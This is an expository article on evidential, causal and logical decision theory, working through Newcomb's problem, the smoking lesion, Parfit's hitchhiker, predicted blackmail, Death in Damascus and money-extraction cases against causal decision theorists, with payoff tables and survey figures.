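# Causal and logical decision theory in Newcomb's problem and the ultimatum game

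## Newcomb's problem and three ways to weigh a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and what it believes. Most decision theorists accept that a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. They disagree about which probabilities to use, and evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and logical decision theory (LDT) give three different answers. The three theories nearly always recommend the same option in everyday choices. They disagree when somebody has predicted what the agent will do, or reasons much as the agent does, and the choice can then make a large difference to how much money the agent gets. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes that philosophers have argued over since 1969.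 The theories also disagree in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing.

### The two boxes

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with a very good record studied the agent and forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now will change what the box contains. The agent knows all of this.

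| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, invented the puzzle. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, which he called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then published "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" in 1969. A few years later he reviewed letters about the problem from *Scientific American* readers and reported the results in Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two; most of the others thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent. Professional philosophers lean slightly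 towards two boxes. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose two and 31.2% chose one, according to *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

People can evade Newcomb's problem when it is stated loosely. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026), a defence of CDT, sets out conditions that rule out most of these evasions. The predictor is right equally often about people who take one box and people who take two. The agent cares only about the money from this single round, and values each extra dollar as much as the last. The agent also has ample time to think after the predictor has either filled the box or left it empty. This last condition matters because thinking done before the prediction could causally influence it, which might remove the conflict between causal and evidential reasoning. Nozick's version blocks another evasion by having the predictor leave the box empty if she expects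 the agent to leave the choice to a random event.

### What it means to suppose an act

A student wonders whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, study is wasted effort. If she is going to fail, study is wasted effort too. So she decides not to bother. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, and the mistake is easy to spot: studying makes passing more likely. An expected-utility calculation takes this into account. For each act *a*, one multiplies the utility U of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act, and adds up the results:

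EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) · U(o)

Suppose passing has a utility of 100, the effort of studying has a utility of −10, and studying raises the chance of passing from 30% to 80%. The expected utility of studying is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, compared with 0.3 × 100 = 30 for not studying.

The theories differ over what "if" means in that formula. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* illustrates the ambiguity with two sentences that philosophers often use. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is true only if, say, a second gunman was ready. We judge the first sentence by supposing we have learned that Oswald was innocent, and the second by imagining that history went differently from the moment of the shot.

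An agent who follows EDT supposes its own acts as news. It chooses the act that it would be most pleased to learn it had performed, and its formula uses ordinary conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given that the agent did *a*. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use a small example to show why that may be the wrong quantity. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Anyone who learned that a sensible agent had picked up the $1 would guess that she had a reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she were to take the $1, she would end up $99 poorer than if she had taken the $100.

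CDT is the rule that an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing conditional probabilities with the probabilities of counterfactuals, which are statements of the form "if I were to do *a*, then *o* would happen". Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978, reprinted 1981), worked the suggestion out in public. With the symbol □→ for "if … were so, … would be so", it reads:

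EU(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) · U(o)

Philosophers have often relied on intuition for the probabilities of the counterfactuals. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a procedure for calculating them, using a graph with arrows from causes to their effects. In one of his examples, the season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the pavement. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season, but someone who switches it on by hand does not, because her action replaces the usual cause. Pearl writes this intervention as do(sprinkler on). To calculate its effects, one removes the arrows leading into the sprinkler variable, sets its value, and recomputes only the variables downstream.

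In symbols, the graph assigns to each complete state of affairs *x* the product of the probabilities P(xᵢ | paᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes of the variable Xᵢ. An intervention on one variable, Xⱼ, drops that variable's own factor from the product:

P(x | do(Xⱼ = xⱼ)) = Π P(xᵢ | paᵢ), taken over every i except j

The causal formula then becomes EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o). In a graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition causes both the act and the prediction, the prediction determines the opaque box's contents, and the act and the contents determine the payoff. No path of arrows runs from the act to the contents, so evaluating do(one-box) does not change the probability that the box is full.

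Under logical decision theory (LDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of an algorithm. It chooses the output that would be best, taking into account everything that depends on that output, including any prediction of what the agent will do.

### Working the problem

Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy. An EDT agent who imagines learning that it took one box gives the full box a probability of *p*. If it imagines learning that it took both, it gives the full box a probability of 1 − *p*. The two acts score as follows:

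One-box: p × $1,000,000

Two-box: (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

One-boxing comes out ahead whenever 2,000,000 × *p* is greater than 1,001,000, which is to say whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005.

| Accuracy p | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
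| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Many of the *Scientific American* readers found the same cutoff, which is 1/2 + s/(2M) for a small prize *s* and a large prize *M*. A predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin flip can therefore exceed it if *M* is large enough relative to *s*. Nozick pointed out that the cutoff would be somewhat different for an agent who values the millionth dollar less than the first. The low cutoff weakens the complaint that Newcomb's problem is science fiction. Near-perfect prediction of human choices may well be science fiction, but Neal argues that a predictor could exceed the cutoff today by using ordinary statistical patterns among people.

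For a CDT agent, let *q* be its probability that the opaque box is full. Neither act changes *q*:

One-box: q × $1,000,000

Two-box: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 for every value of *q*. The predictor's accuracy does not appear in the comparison at all, so a CDT agent takes both boxes even when *p* is 1. It need not fool itself about what it will find. A CDT agent who is sure that it will take both boxes, and who knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, sets *q* at 0.01. It then expects $11,000 from taking both boxes and calculates that taking one would bring $10,000. Some readers had supposed that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor, and Nozick corrected them in Gardner's column: the two-boxer fully believes that he will walk away with only $1,000, and still thinks it best to take both. (Whether the greater wealth of one-boxers counts against him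 is a further dispute.)

The economist William Bamberger was one of the few two-boxers who tried to explain where one-boxers go wrong. He thought they compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when they should compare the two payoffs open to a single person. Nozick thought the problem remained even then. A single person still needs a probability that the box is full, and the two sides disagree about whether that probability should vary with the act.

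### Dominance, and why many philosophers left EDT

Two-boxers can argue for their choice without using probabilities. One act dominates another if it is better in at least one state of the world and worse in none. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in each column of the payoff table, so it dominates one-boxing. Nozick presented the puzzle as a conflict between choosing the dominant act and maximising expected utility, calculated with conditional probabilities.

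Dominance reasoning can mislead, as it did the student who would not open her books. Its result also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose the columns of the table were "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Two-boxing would then pay $1,000 or $1,001,000, one-boxing would pay $1,000,000 or $0, and neither act would dominate. One could allow dominance reasoning only where the probabilities of the states do not vary with the act, which would rule out both the student's argument and the two-boxer's. Nozick formulated this rule in his original essay but rejected it because of a story about a man who does not know which of two men is his father.

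One of the men who might be the son's father died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for the disease also produces a tendency toward scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but he chooses baseball because choosing academia would be a sign that he carries the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice of career is evidence about who his father was but has no effect on it. According to Nozick, dominance reasoning is safe when the acts do not *influence* the states, even if they are evidence about them.

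Philosophers now most often cite the smoking lesion version of this case, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms (1980). In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent does not know whether she has the lesion. She gains 1,000 units of utility if she smokes and 1,000,000 if she does not die of cancer.

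If 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have the lesion, her probability of cancer is 0.892 given that she smokes and 0.108 given that she abstains. By the EDT formula, smoking scores 109,000 and abstaining scores 892,000, so she abstains. By the CDT formula, her probability of cancer is the same either way, so smoking is worth 1,000 more. Nearly everyone sides with CDT in this case. Abstaining is evidence that her arteries are healthy but does nothing to make them healthier, and critics of EDT call choosing on this basis "managing the news". Egan describes the case against EDT as resting on such examples in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, a paper that goes on to attack CDT.

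The smoking lesion problem is a challenge for one-boxers because it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In both, a fact that the agent's choice cannot affect determines whether the agent gets the larger benefit, and the agent chooses whether to add a smaller, certain one. Gibbard and Harper concluded that nobody can consistently take one box and also smoke. If it is absurd to abstain from smoking in the lesion problem, then by analogy it is absurd to turn down the $1,000.

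There are two ways to resist this argument. The first is Ellery Eells's tickle defence of EDT. The agent can already feel her craving for a cigarette, and the craving is evidence of the lesion. Once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence, so EDT lets her smoke. By parallel reasoning, EDT also tells her to take both boxes, so the defence gives up the verdict in Newcomb's problem that had made the theory attractive. The second way is to deny the analogy with Newcomb's problem. Nozick himself cautioned that a clear case does not settle a difficult one merely by resembling it, because whatever makes the difficult case difficult may also be a reason to decide it differently. Unlike a lesion, a predictor forms a view of how the agent will choose. The smoking lesion is strong evidence that conditional probability is the wrong guide in at least some choices, but weaker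 evidence that causation is the right guide in all of them.

### Games, best replies and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory deals with several agents who each want something and whose payoffs depend on one another's choices. Newcomb's problem is not strictly a game, because the predictor has no preferences among the outcomes. A *best reply* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given the other players' strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the rest, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A game may have several equilibria. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is one and both keeping right is another.

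In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other player does, so it dominates cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would be far better off if both cooperated.

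These payoffs are the same as those in Newcomb's problem, with the other player's cooperation in place of the full box. A player finds a best reply by holding the other player's strategy fixed and varying her own, just as a CDT agent holds the contents of the box fixed. This method is hard to fault when the players are strangers with nothing in common. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Gibbard and Harper, and separately Lewis, saw a Newcomb problem when the players are psychological twins, each of whom knows that the other thinks exactly as she does. Each twin faces the problem because her own cooperation is excellent evidence that her twin cooperates too, but has no effect on her twin's choice.

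## Other cases in which causal decision theory predictably ends with less

### Copies, friends and voters

Psychological twins might still differ in some small way. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) removes that possibility with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, such as two runs of one computer program, who each know that the other is identical. If both cooperate, each gets 2 units of utility, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

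A CDT agent assigns probability *p* to the copy cooperating and holds *p* fixed while comparing its options. Cooperating is worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever *p* is, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way and defects too, so each gets 1 when each could have had 2. The agent gave weight to outcomes in which the two act differently, although it knows those outcomes cannot occur.

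Cooperating can also pay more when the players are not exact copies. If the other player matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, agents who cooperate average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while agents who defect average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein grant that a programmer would sometimes do well to follow CDT here. If she can alter one of the two agents after the copying, she should make that one defect, but if she is writing the code that both will run, she should make them cooperate.

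It is an open question how far this carries over to people, who are not copies of one another. Douglas Hofstadter describes an informal test in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). In 1983, when he was a columnist for *Scientific American*, he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose one move, "C" (cooperate) or "D" (defect), to play in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would therefore earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter told them not to consult one another and said that they were all about equally bright.

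Hofstadter thought the rational choice was to cooperate. If two schoolchildren in different states divide 507 by 13, both get 39 without influencing each other. In the same way, he argued, ideal reasoners who face the same problem will all reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that is best when everybody gives it. He called people who reason like this "superrational". Most of his friends did not reason this way. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the problem and wanted to cooperate, but defected because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Robert Axelrod, known for showing how well cooperation does when the game is repeated, had no qualms about defecting.

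Fourteen players defected and 6 cooperated. (Arbital reverses the two numbers.) J. V. Howard, who later wrote about the tournament, thought most of the players had accepted the dominance argument. Each defector earned $43. Each cooperator earned $15, less than the $19 each player would have earned if everyone had defected. A player gains by cooperating in this game only if enough of the others choose as she does. If everyone else is going to defect regardless, she needs at least seven people whose choices match hers, since she would then earn 7 × $3 = $21 by cooperating and $19 by defecting. If some of the others are going to cooperate regardless, she needs as many as ten. These twenty clever friends split 14 to 6, so their choices were probably not that closely matched, and the result gives little support to the superrational argument as a guide to play among real people.

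Voting involves much larger groups, and Arbital describes it as one of the most plausible everyday uses of LDT. Suppose the right election result is worth $1,000 to a selfish voter, going to the polls costs her $20 in time, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome. CDT values her vote at a tenth of a cent, so she stays at home. Now suppose that 50,000 people share her reasons closely enough that they will all vote or all stay at home, and that a group of this size has a one-in-ten chance of deciding the election. If they vote, each gains an average of $100 at a cost of $20. An LDT agent weighs the whole group's chance of deciding the election against the whole group's costs.

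The two theories also assign credit differently. Suppose a million people vote in an election whose result is worth $1 billion. Under CDT, no single vote made any difference if the margin is three votes, but if the margin is one vote, half a million winners may each claim to have produced the full billion. In Arbital's alternative account, 50,000 like-minded people in an election won by 3% produced the billion together and shared the burden of producing it.

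Voting is weaker evidence against CDT than the copy dilemma. A CDT agent who cares about the whole $1 billion, not only her own share, values a one-in-a-million chance of securing it at $1,000, so she has ample reason to vote. The size of the cohort is also a guess. Many people vote the same way for different reasons, and if supporters of the other candidate also reason the same way as the cohort, some of the extra votes cancel out.

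### Paying once the benefit has arrived

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert when a selfish driver pulls up. He will take her to the city only if she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He cannot force her to pay, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the traveller values her survival at $1,000,000.

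Suppose the traveller follows CDT. Once she reaches the city, paying the driver can no longer help her, so she would keep the money. She can work this out in the desert, so she cannot honestly promise to pay. The driver notices and leaves her there 99 times out of 100. Travellers who would refuse to pay lose $990,000 on average. Travellers who would pay lose $10,990 on average, because there is a 1% chance that the driver misjudges them and leaves them behind, and a 99% chance that they hand over $1,000.

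An EDT agent does no better. By the time she has to decide whether to pay, she knows that she has survived, so paying would not be evidence of anything good and would leave her $1,000 poorer.

Arbital compares the hitchhiker to a central bank that wants markets to believe it will never rescue a reckless institution. If a large bank fails, a rescue will look far more convenient than a collapse, and the central bank will already have received the benefits of the earlier belief. Investors can foresee this and discount the central bank's warnings. The comparison is only partial, because real central banks also have reputations to protect, which gives even a CDT agent some reason to refuse a rescue.

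The hitchhiker's problem is very close to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if she expects the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000 in the small one. A CDT agent who sees two full boxes takes both, for $1,001,000, because leaving the $1,000 would not cause anything good. An EDT agent also takes both, because it can already see the million and its choice provides no further evidence about what the box contains. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the large box empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, agents who would take both full boxes average $11,000, while agents who would leave the $1,000 average $990,010, provided they take both boxes when the large one is empty.

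EDT agents take one box here when they cannot see inside it but both when they can, so they would do much better if they never looked. An EDT agent would pay not to see inside the box, although economists ordinarily assume that free information cannot make a rational agent worse off.

Many people think the traveller should pay the driver but would take both transparent boxes. The payoffs are nearly the same, because in each case the agent receives something worth $1,000,000 if somebody predicts that it will later give up $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the wording explains the difference. The first story emphasizes death in the desert and the second emphasizes the spare $1,000. Cheating a rescuer also seems immoral. If they are right, intuitions about either case deserve less trust than people usually give them.

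### A guard and a blackmailer

A CDT agent can foresee some of these losses and will pay to prevent them. Arbital describes an agent who learns, before the predictor has studied it, that it will face the ordinary Newcomb's problem. For $10 it can hire an armed guard who will threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes. Hiring the guard *causes* the predictor to expect one-boxing. With a 99% accurate predictor, this raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so the agent hires the guard.

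After the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, someone unexpectedly offers to send the guard away for another $10. The agent accepts, because the contents of the box are already settled and without the guard it can take an extra $1,000. It has now spent $20 to hire and dismiss the guard. It would make the second payment even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen the whole exchange and left the box empty. If the predictor had done so, the agent would end up with $980.

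The reversal happens only if the second offer surprises the agent, because an agent who expected it would know that the guard would be gone when needed, and would not hire him. If the offer surprised the predictor too, the agent would probably still do well, leaving with $1,000,980. Arbital objects to the reversal itself, which resembles paying to throw a switch and then paying to throw it back. Causal decision theorists can reply that the agent's circumstances changed between the two payments, because it lost its influence over the box.

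Other people can exploit this pattern through blackmail. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a blackmailer holds information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that, once started, will publish it within 24 hours unless the victim sends her $1,000, and she cannot stop the program herself. She does not want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly.

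When the letter arrives, CDT and EDT agents both compare a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pay. Because the blackmailer can predict this, she sends the letter to both of them, but never to an agent who would refuse. Soares and Fallenstein describe a larger version in which an AI system that trades on the stock market gives up $100 million to stop a computer virus that would cost it at least $150 million. A researcher who has read the system's code releases the virus only because he is sure that the system will pay.

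Paying is sometimes the better policy, even against such a simple blackmailer. Suppose she sometimes wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. If this happens 0.09% of the time, a refuser loses $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 that a payer loses. At 0.11%, the refuser loses $1,100 on average, so paying is cheaper. Whether refusing is better therefore depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. It also depends on her backing off when she expects a refusal, and some blackmailers may not.

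### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced decision theorists to an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death tells the man he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting because his appointment book already listed Aleppo.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) adds dollar values to the story. The agent values survival at $1,000 and can either stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death, whose predictions are always correct, predicted the choice yesterday. The agent will die wherever it goes, so it may as well stay and save the dollar.

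A CDT agent has trouble deciding what to do. It treats Death's location as independent of its own choice, but its beliefs about that location depend on what it expects to do. If it starts out 90% confident that it will stay, it is also 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Staying then looks worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, and fleeing looks worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But as the agent becomes more confident that it will flee, it also becomes more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying starts to look more attractive.

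The philosopher James Joyce argues that the agent should keep revising its beliefs until they settle, which happens when it is 50.05% confident that it will stay and each option looks worth $499.50. Joyce allows the agent to choose either option at that point. Soares and Levinstein assume that it chooses at random with those same probabilities, using a method that Death can nonetheless predict. The agent then flees to Aleppo almost half the time, paying a dollar and dying anyway. The average loss is only about 50 cents, and a CDT agent who broke the tie by staying would avoid it.

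A variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed is harder to dismiss. Travel to Aleppo is now free, and somebody offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether the agent will buy the coin but not how it will land. An agent who uses the coin to pick a city has an even chance of surviving, so the purchase is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. Without the coin, the agent is certain to die. A CDT agent who follows Joyce's procedure turns the coin down because, whatever it believes about Death's location, it calculates that at least one city is worth $500 or more and the coin only $499.

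Some other version of CDT might buy the coin, so Soares and Levinstein add a case in which one option is better in practice but causally dominated. The agent can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If it dies on Olympus, it gets to talk with the gods, which it values at $1,501. After the cost of the climb, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

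| Agent goes to | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

In every column, either city beats Olympus. Any standard version of CDT therefore rules out climbing Olympus, and the agent dies in one of the cities with nothing. An agent who takes the prediction into account knows that its outcome must be on the diagonal of the table, where Olympus pays $500 and the cities pay $0.

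### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

Nobody has much to gain from setting up Newcomb's problem or the case with Death on a mountain. The two-boxer in Newcomb's problem also never loses money it already had, because it expects the opaque box to be empty and so would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for a case in which a CDT agent willingly gives money to someone else.

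In the first case, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. She filled only the second box if she expected him to buy the first, and both if she expected him to buy nothing. Buyer and seller agree that her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she cannot predict.

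Whichever box the buyer picks, it holds $3 only if the seller predicted his choice incorrectly, which happens a quarter of the time. His average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. He can avoid this loss by buying nothing.

A CDT buyer assigns probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ to the seller having predicted that he would buy the first or the second box, and *p*₀ to her having predicted that he would buy neither. Each box is full unless she predicted he would buy it, so the first is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, these two sums add up to 1 + *p*₀, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. He therefore expects a net gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from one of the boxes, and because his choice cannot change what is in it, he buys.

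Once he has paid, his choice is evidence of what the seller probably predicted, so he now agrees with her that his box is empty with probability 0.75. He could have foreseen before buying that he would regret it.

A seller whose accuracy is only ½ + ε, rather than 75%, can still make a profit by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). For example, a seller who is right 51% of the time could put in $2.02. The CDT buyer would expect to gain at least a cent, but would lose about a cent on average. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against human visitors. By October 2020 it had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it had lost.

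An average loss may not persuade a causal decision theorist, since the dispute is about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is due on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

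On Monday the buyer knows that he follows CDT and will buy a box on Tuesday. He expects that purchase to lose $0.25 on average, just as an outside observer would. He would rather lose $0.20, so he pays that on Monday to avoid the purchase. He could have turned down both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*, and they have long used Dutch books to argue that rational agents must have coherent beliefs and preferences.

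The reply available in the guard example does not work here. The agent who dismissed the guard had lost its influence over the box between the two payments, whereas the buyer makes both his Monday and Tuesday decisions after the prediction and learns nothing important between them. He disagrees with himself only because on Monday he treats Tuesday's choice as predictable, and on Tuesday he calculates as though it were not.

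The buyer would make a profit by tossing a coin if the seller could not predict the toss. But an ordinary CDT agent never strictly prefers to toss a coin, so the theory doesn't require him to. And if the seller can see whether he is tossing a coin, she can empty both boxes when he does, and a CDT buyer will then choose a box without tossing a coin.

Some causal decision theorists require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is sure of making it. This does not help in the original sale, where no option qualifies. If the buyer is sure he will buy one box, the other looks better. If he is sure he will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full and he wants to buy one. Another amendment has the agent follow the plan it would have committed to at the start. This saves the $0.20 on Monday but does not help in the one-step sale, where there is no earlier moment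 to plan.

A more promising repair gives up exact probabilities. The buyer considers several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judges each option by its worst case. He then buys nothing. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so yields an extra $1,000 on every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their one-step sale a "devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". It is a strong objection to orthodox CDT, the version decision theorists usually formulate, but an agent who accepts this repair can decline the sale and remain a two-boxer.

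### The verdicts side by side

The table gives each theory's choice and the average result. The predictor is 99% accurate in both versions of Newcomb's problem and in the hitchhiker case, and 75% accurate in the box sales. In the other cases the prediction or the match is perfect, except that nobody can predict the random coin. The copy dilemma uses the dollar payoffs from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma.

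EDT agents avoid many of the losses that CDT agents suffer, but they also lose in the hitchhiker, transparent-box and blackmail cases. In these cases, they have already seen what their choice would otherwise have been evidence about. LDT agents still take the prediction into account, and they do better in all three.

| Case | CDT | EDT | LDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both: $11,000 | Takes one: $990,000 | Takes one: $990,000 |
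| Exact copy | Defects: $1,000 | Cooperates: $1,000,000 | Cooperates: $1,000,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Would not pay: −$990,000 | Would not pay: −$990,000 | Pays: −$10,990 |
| Transparent boxes | Takes both if full: $11,000 | Takes both if full: $11,000 | Takes one if full: $990,010 |
| Predicted blackmail | Pays: −$1,000 | Pays: −$1,000 | Would refuse: $0 |
| Death in Damascus | Flees about half the time: −$0.50 | Stays: $0 | Stays: $0 |
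| Damascus with a random coin for sale | Declines the coin: $0 | Buys it: $499 | Buys it: $499 |
| Death on Olympus | Goes to a city: $0 | Climbs: $500 | Climbs: $500 |
| One-step box sale | Buys a box: −$0.25 | Buys nothing: $0 | Buys nothing: $0 |
| Two-step box sale | Pays to cancel: −$0.20 | Declines both offers: $0 | Declines both offers: $0 |

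## The case for causal decision theory

CDT agents do worst, or tie for worst, in every row of that table. Specialists in decision theory know about these losses, but most of them still accept CDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem, which is to take both boxes. In the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, philosophers as a whole leaned slightly towards two boxes, and 31% of the 1,071 who gave a view on the problem gave some answer other than one box or two, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The 48 who work on decision theory were much less divided, with 73% favouring two boxes and 21% favouring one, according to a breakdown in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Forty-eight is a small group, and people who already find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to specialise in decision theory.

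### Nothing the agent does can change the box

EDT ranks acts by how welcome they would be as news, which Gibbard and Harper called their "value". CDT ranks them by how well they bring about what the agent wants, which Gibbard and Harper called their "utility". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these auspiciousness and efficacy. The two rankings usually agree. When they don't, causal decision theorists say that an agent should choose the more effective act, because she wants good results and not just signs of them. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is a strong sign that the opaque box contains $1 million, but it doesn't put the money there, and it costs the agent the $1,000 in the other box.

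David Lewis put the theory in a form that makes no use of counterfactual probabilities. He defined a dependency hypothesis, K, as a complete account of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. An act's expected utility is then:

EU(a) = Σ P(K) · U(K and a)

The two hypotheses in Newcomb's problem are that the opaque box holds the million whatever the agent does and that it is empty whatever she does. Lewis insisted on weighting each hypothesis K by P(K), not P(K | a). She has no influence over which hypothesis is true, so imagining that she takes one box should not change the weight she gives to each. James Joyce later proved a general theorem about agents whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions. The theorem yields either CDT or EDT, depending on how one interprets its probabilities.

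Lewis's formula explains why causal decision theorists trust the dominance argument, also called the argument by cases. One of the two hypotheses is already true, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more under either, so the agent doesn't need to know which one is true.

Nozick illustrated the argument by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind but is not allowed to speak. Whether the box contains the million or nothing, she hopes you will take both boxes. You know what she would advise without hearing it, and Neal asks why you shouldn't follow that advice.

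One could answer that the friend's advice suits someone who has already looked. The philosopher John Pollock described a case that tests this answer. Suppose the predictor relies on a gene that inclines people towards one choice or the other, and after she has made her prediction, somebody unexpectedly offers you a genetic test for $500. The result would tell you what is in the box, and you would then take both boxes either way. An EDT agent who expects to take one box thinks that the million is probably there. Unless it regards buying the test as bad news, it should be willing to pay $500 for the result, because it would then take both boxes and gain the extra $1,000. Neal thinks it would be more sensible to take both boxes at once and save the $500.

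Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that the agent faces a different problem after the test, because her choice is no longer a sign of what the box contains. Anyone who assumes that this change can't matter because nothing causal has changed has already assumed that EDT is wrong. The reply is fair, so the argument about the friend behind the box will mostly persuade people who already think that only causal influence matters.

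Causal decision theorists apply the same reasoning when the predictor is certain to be right. One-boxers say the choice is then between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Howard Sobel, a defender of CDT, answered that a person who takes one box and gets the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Sobel's answer is harder to accept than the ordinary argument, because it compares her winnings with an outcome she knew would not happen.

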